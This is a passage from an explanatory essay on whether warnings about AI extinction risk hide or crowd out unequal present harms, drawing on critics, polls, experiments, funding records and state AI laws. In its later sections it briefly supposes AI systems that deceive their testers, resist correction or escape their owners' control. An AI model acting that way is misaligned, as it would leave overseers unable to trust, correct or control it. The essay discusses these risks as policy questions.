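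In 2025 Noble recalled her prediction that AI would become a major human rights issue, which could come true whether or not machines ever escape control. The closest thing to a direct answer came in September 2026, when she was the guest in Harriot's *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?* (2026). Harriot asks whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism, and sums up her view as "we might not have to choose". The phrase is his, and it seems more consistent with seeing AI as a tool of those older forces than with dismissing the danger.

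Benjamin spoke about such fears in 2023 but did not address the statement itself. In her TEDWomen talk that autumn, "Is Technology Our Savior — or Our Slayer?", she objected that both descriptions leave out the people who decide what to build. In a 2024 essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, "The New Artificial Intelligentsia", she argued that AI's evangelists present self-interest as concern for humanity. She asks whose imagined future everyone else has to live in. That is a good question about a Mars colony or a plan for superintelligence, but we can't learn from it whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers.

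Crawford's answer predates the 2023 warnings, and a direct reply from her is hard to find. In the conclusion of *Atlas of AI* (2021), she calls utopian and dystopian accounts of AI "metaphysical twins". One treats AI as the solution to every problem and the other as the greatest peril. She argues that both place power in the technology itself, so people can overlook the politics around it, including racial inequality and the exploitation of workers. Her February 2024 column in *Nature* was about the energy and water that generative AI uses.

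Her criticism works well against anyone who talks about AI as if people had no control over it. It works less well against the March 2023 letter, whose signatories blamed a race between laboratories and asked governments to step in. Political choices determine who builds AI and who is exposed to its risks, but a catastrophe could still happen.

A later appeal was closer to the four scholars' concerns. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists lost jobs and civil liberties among the reasons, as well as extinction. None of the four is among the signatories he names, but his list is short and the Future of Life Institute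 reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October, so any of them may still have signed. Buolamwini could support the demand for public consent without changing her mind about superintelligent agents.

### What AI can now do

Some of these arguments depend on what AI could do at the time. In 2021 Crawford wrote that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". In 2023 Buolamwini treated superintelligence as hypothetical and distant, and wrote that AI would not solve poverty, discrimination or climate change.

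In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable in general. Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* that month. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

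This makes it much harder to treat machines that out-think experts as science fiction. Crawford's claim that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent" now holds only in part. AI still isn't artificial in her sense, since the proof came from data centres that people built and powered, but "nor intelligent" is difficult to defend as a statement about ability. Anyone who gave extinction a negligible probability because AI could not reason also needs a new argument.

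The case for extinction risk also includes the separate claims that a system would have goals of its own and would resist its owners, and the proof is not evidence for either. Gebru remains unpersuaded. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that technology leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. A system can prove a theorem and still be unreliable at other work, but "faulty" no longer describes everything these systems do.

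Buolamwini's claim about poverty still holds because she based it on politics. She wrote that societies that put profit ahead of people do not have a technical problem. Her worry about overreliance may become even more relevant as the systems improve. She told Syed that the people an institution brings in at the last minute to check a machine are "tokenistic at best". A hospital that has seen AI out-reason mathematicians may be slower to question an AI's score for a patient.

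## Does talk of a threat to humanity hide or displace unequal harms?

Critics of the extinction warnings make two complaints that people often treat as one. The first is that talk of a threat to "humanity" hides how much more AI hurts some people than others, because the word suggests a single victim. The second is that time, money and lawmaking spent on extinction would otherwise have gone to people whom AI is already hurting. Either could be true without the other. A speech might hide unequal harms without changing any budget, and a foundation might describe present harms accurately while moving its grants to extinction research.

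### Who counts as "humanity"?

The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, published in May 2023, mentions no particular group of people. Critics distrust that omission for much the same reason that Buolamwini and Gebru distrusted average error rates, which can be low even when a system performs badly for one group.

The sharpest version of this objection comes from Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal. She used to work at Google, where she organised employees against a contract to build vision software for military drones. In May 2023 Fast Company asked her about Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than a machine takeover (*Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*). She said she heard it as "Those aren't existential to me." She argued that Hinton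 had millions of dollars, so present harms did not affect his existence, whereas a superintelligent machine would threaten even men like him.

Whittaker made this argument more generally in a Slate interview, which *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* excerpts. She says AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate disaster. She argues that if a danger counts as existential only once it reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", then harm to everyone else does not matter until that person shares it. She calls this "another way of sitting on our hands".

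This is only half right about what the term means. Bostrom's definition does exclude most disasters that spare the rich, but it also excludes a disease that kills only billionaires. Whittaker's argument is stronger as a criticism of practice. Disasters usually reach the best-protected people last, so a government that acted only on threats to everyone would act too late for most of its citizens. Her argument is much weaker against someone who wants action on both unequal harms and threats to humanity, as Hinton said he did.

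Another reply is that extinction would kill marginalised people too. It would kill about 1.5 billion people in Africa, most of whom have benefited little from AI. A cleaner in Nairobi would die just as the head of OpenAI would, though she would have gained far less from the technology. Anyone who cares most about people with the least power therefore has reason to care about extinction, unless its probability is negligible.

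Extinction would kill everyone, but lesser catastrophes harm people very unequally. At the end of 2021, a year after Covid-19 vaccinations began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, and there is little reason to expect a fairer response to a disease designed with AI's help. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, similarly argues that disinformation is likely to do more damage there than in rich countries; Kenya had misinformation wars even before language models existed.

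Some existential catastrophes would also be unequal. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, its members might live comfortably. So the word "humanity" can mislead even someone who cares only about existential risk.

People also have an unequal say in what companies build. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. They describe an "illusion of neutrality", in which concentrating on extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees it would be bad. Attention then moves to making a coming superintelligence safe, and away from which systems people want, who should develop them and under what constraints.

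They are right that agreeing an outcome is bad doesn't settle who should have the power to prevent it. But people who fear extinction also have reason to demand democratic control, since everyone's life is at stake.

### Is extinction a worry of the privileged?

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk took over the company and eliminated the team. She told Rolling Stone India that "Doomer or existentialist people" tend to share a race, a gender and an income level. She said they are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they think the world's biggest problems are things like whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon.

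This description fits the campaign's best-known figures, since Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are all men and none of them is poor, but it doesn't fit the American public. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent said very or somewhat. Men and women gave similar answers, and Black respondents were, if anything, a little more worried than white ones. The large difference was by age. In a follow-up poll of 1,000 people that month, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30 per cent of those 65 or over.

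In early June 2023, YouGov asked 2,000 people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk (*Views on AI*, 2023). Of these, 55 per cent agreed, 18 per cent disagreed and the rest were unsure. YouGov (2025) found that 43 per cent of people were concerned in June 2025 that AI will end the human race, up from 37 per cent that March.

Breakdowns by income are easier to find for worries about AI in general, and they mostly count against Chowdhury's view. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. Pew Research Center (2026) found that women are more negative than men about the future of AI. When Clearer Thinking averaged people's concern across 16 possible problems with AI, being a woman or spiritual predicted more concern, but household income did not.

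Race is the exception. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), half of white respondents expected AI to affect society badly, compared with 38 per cent of Hispanic respondents and 29 per cent of Black respondents, though the poll included only 144 Black people. Chowdhury might be right that race affects how people see AI, but this question was not about extinction.

Who holds a fear is weak evidence of whether it is justified. A rich man may notice a danger because more ordinary ones don't reach him, and that danger may still be real. Chowdhury's remark is more relevant to whose worries get heard, and she has a point there, since Gebru and Buolamwini had published their warnings years before Hinton's resignation made headlines.

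### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Buolamwini writes in *Unmasking AI* that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The editors of Nature took a similar position in June 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in a reply to them, *Big bang, low bar*.

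The argument for displacement is that people and institutions have limited attention, so time spent on extinction takes time away from other topics. But those topics might have nothing to do with AI. Alarm about one danger of a technology may also make people more curious about its other dangers. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without evidence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and preregistered them by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

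Participants in three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading differed in subject but not in tone. A control group read nothing. In the first study, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated the likelihood and impact of those outcomes, and in the third, they rated all three.

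People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but were not consistently less concerned about immediate harms. Regardless of what they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. They rated the two about the same for impact.

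One result in the second study did look like distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from zero. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a small drop remains possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely.

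This is good evidence against a crude version of the claim, in which frightening people about extinction makes them indifferent to bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants saw five items once and answered straight away. They could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget among applicants. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

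In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. Those about inequality also did badly, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more than others did.

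Worries about jobs and children therefore seem more likely than fear of extinction to crowd unequal harms out of the public's mind, if anything does. The ranking depends partly on the wording, since a single unpopular message pulled down the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take extinction seriously, want campaigners to talk about nearer harms because this could build public demand for rules against the catastrophic ones.

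### Followers, grants and votes

Five other kinds of evidence from 2023, each weak, mostly suggest that talk of extinction did not distract from unequal harms. One is policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential danger. The government had said that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation.

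Google searches for Buolamwini, Whittaker and the Algorithmic Justice League were at least as common after the warnings as before. With general interest in AI held constant, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly more searches for the League and slightly fewer for copyright. On Twitter, critics such as Whittaker, Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained followers faster during the spring's coverage. All of this could simply reflect the AI boom, which drew attention to everyone commenting on it.

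Grants are more relevant to Buolamwini's claim. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, about $114,000 a year, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about $443,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But grants take months to arrange, so the foundations may have made some of these decisions before the warnings could influence them.

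The fifth kind is an analogy with air pollution and climate change. Air pollution kills people now, and worry about climate change does not seem to have stopped rich countries from cleaning their air. But they had begun cleaning it before climate change became a leading concern, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when two worries arise together.

Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That money displaced work on present AI harms only if some of it would otherwise have funded such work. A funder that chose AI because of extinction risk might otherwise have spent the money on malaria.

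Opinion polls can't settle whether talk of extinction hides or displaces unequal harms. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely and did not name AI. If people can expect extinction and still put other issues first, a survey of their worries is a poor guide to what legislators will do or where donors will send money.

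### What lawmakers have done

Recent American state laws seem to support Buolamwini. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most powerful models. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York requires those reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

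Meanwhile, Colorado scaled back the best-known American law against AI discrimination before it took effect. The law, passed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators first postponed it to that June and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on notices and explanations.

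The frontier laws also leave out the kind of harm that the four scholars write about. California's covers "catastrophic" risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, but it would still exclude a hospital score that keeps thousands of sick patients from extra care, one at a time. The complaint that talk of a threat to humanity hides unequal harms is strong here, because a legislature has written the threshold into law.

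The dates do not clearly show that frontier laws pushed discrimination laws aside. Colorado passed its original discrimination law a year after the extinction statement, and four months later California's governor vetoed a stricter frontier bill. Some states have also adopted both kinds of rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and California has had rules on automated discrimination in employment since October 2025.

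Even if discrimination rules were weakened after warnings about extinction, that order would not show that the warnings caused the weakening. Colorado's law applied to employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals, which gave many businesses a reason to lobby against it, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. Democrats and Republicans are also further apart on discrimination than on extinction. In early 2026 YouGov found that 70 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on discrimination, while 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans feared that some technology would end the human race.

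The federal government added to the pressure. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had dealt with both kinds of danger. In an order that December he singled out Colorado's law, saying that it might force AI models to produce false results. He objected to discrimination rules themselves, and his objection did not depend on any talk of extinction.

Better evidence of displacement would come from legislators who dropped a bill on discrimination to make time for one on frontier AI. The closest evidence Müller and Spielkamp offer is that an Open Philanthropy programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The fellowship shows how people worried about extinction gained access to a lawmaker, but not what Heinrich would have worked on without them.

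### The people who control AI

After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong to think talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He doesn't think the claim holds for policy either. In his view, people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

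He had also objected to the extinction statement on other grounds. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in response that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who use it "to accumulate power and wealth". They wrote that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. In their view, the executives who signed were best placed to gather such power, and the regulation those executives proposed could entrench it. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce existing harms and prepare for new ones, with a larger role for the groups missing from the list of signatories. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superintelligent systems at all.

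Focusing on the few companies involved in both unequal harms and extinction risk joins the two concerns better than most attempts do. A law that protects whistleblowers helps an engineer who finds that a model deceives its testers, and it could equally help one who finds that a product fails on Black patients. Concentrated control also links Crawford's complaint about who profits from AI to the fear that a small group will use it to rule permanently.

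The two concerns only partly overlap, however. Lazar and colleagues assumed that runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That was reasonable in June 2023, but it is harder to rely on now that AI systems are proving theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove. If a system did escape its owners' control, who owned it would matter much less. Spreading power more widely could even make an escape more likely, because more organisations would be building such systems and any one of them could lose control.

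The practical work also differs. An outside auditor with access to a company's models could look for both unequal error rates and signs that a model resists correction, but these need different tests and different experts. Whatever a legislature says about humanity, it makes the choice Buolamwini was worried about if it funds only one of them.
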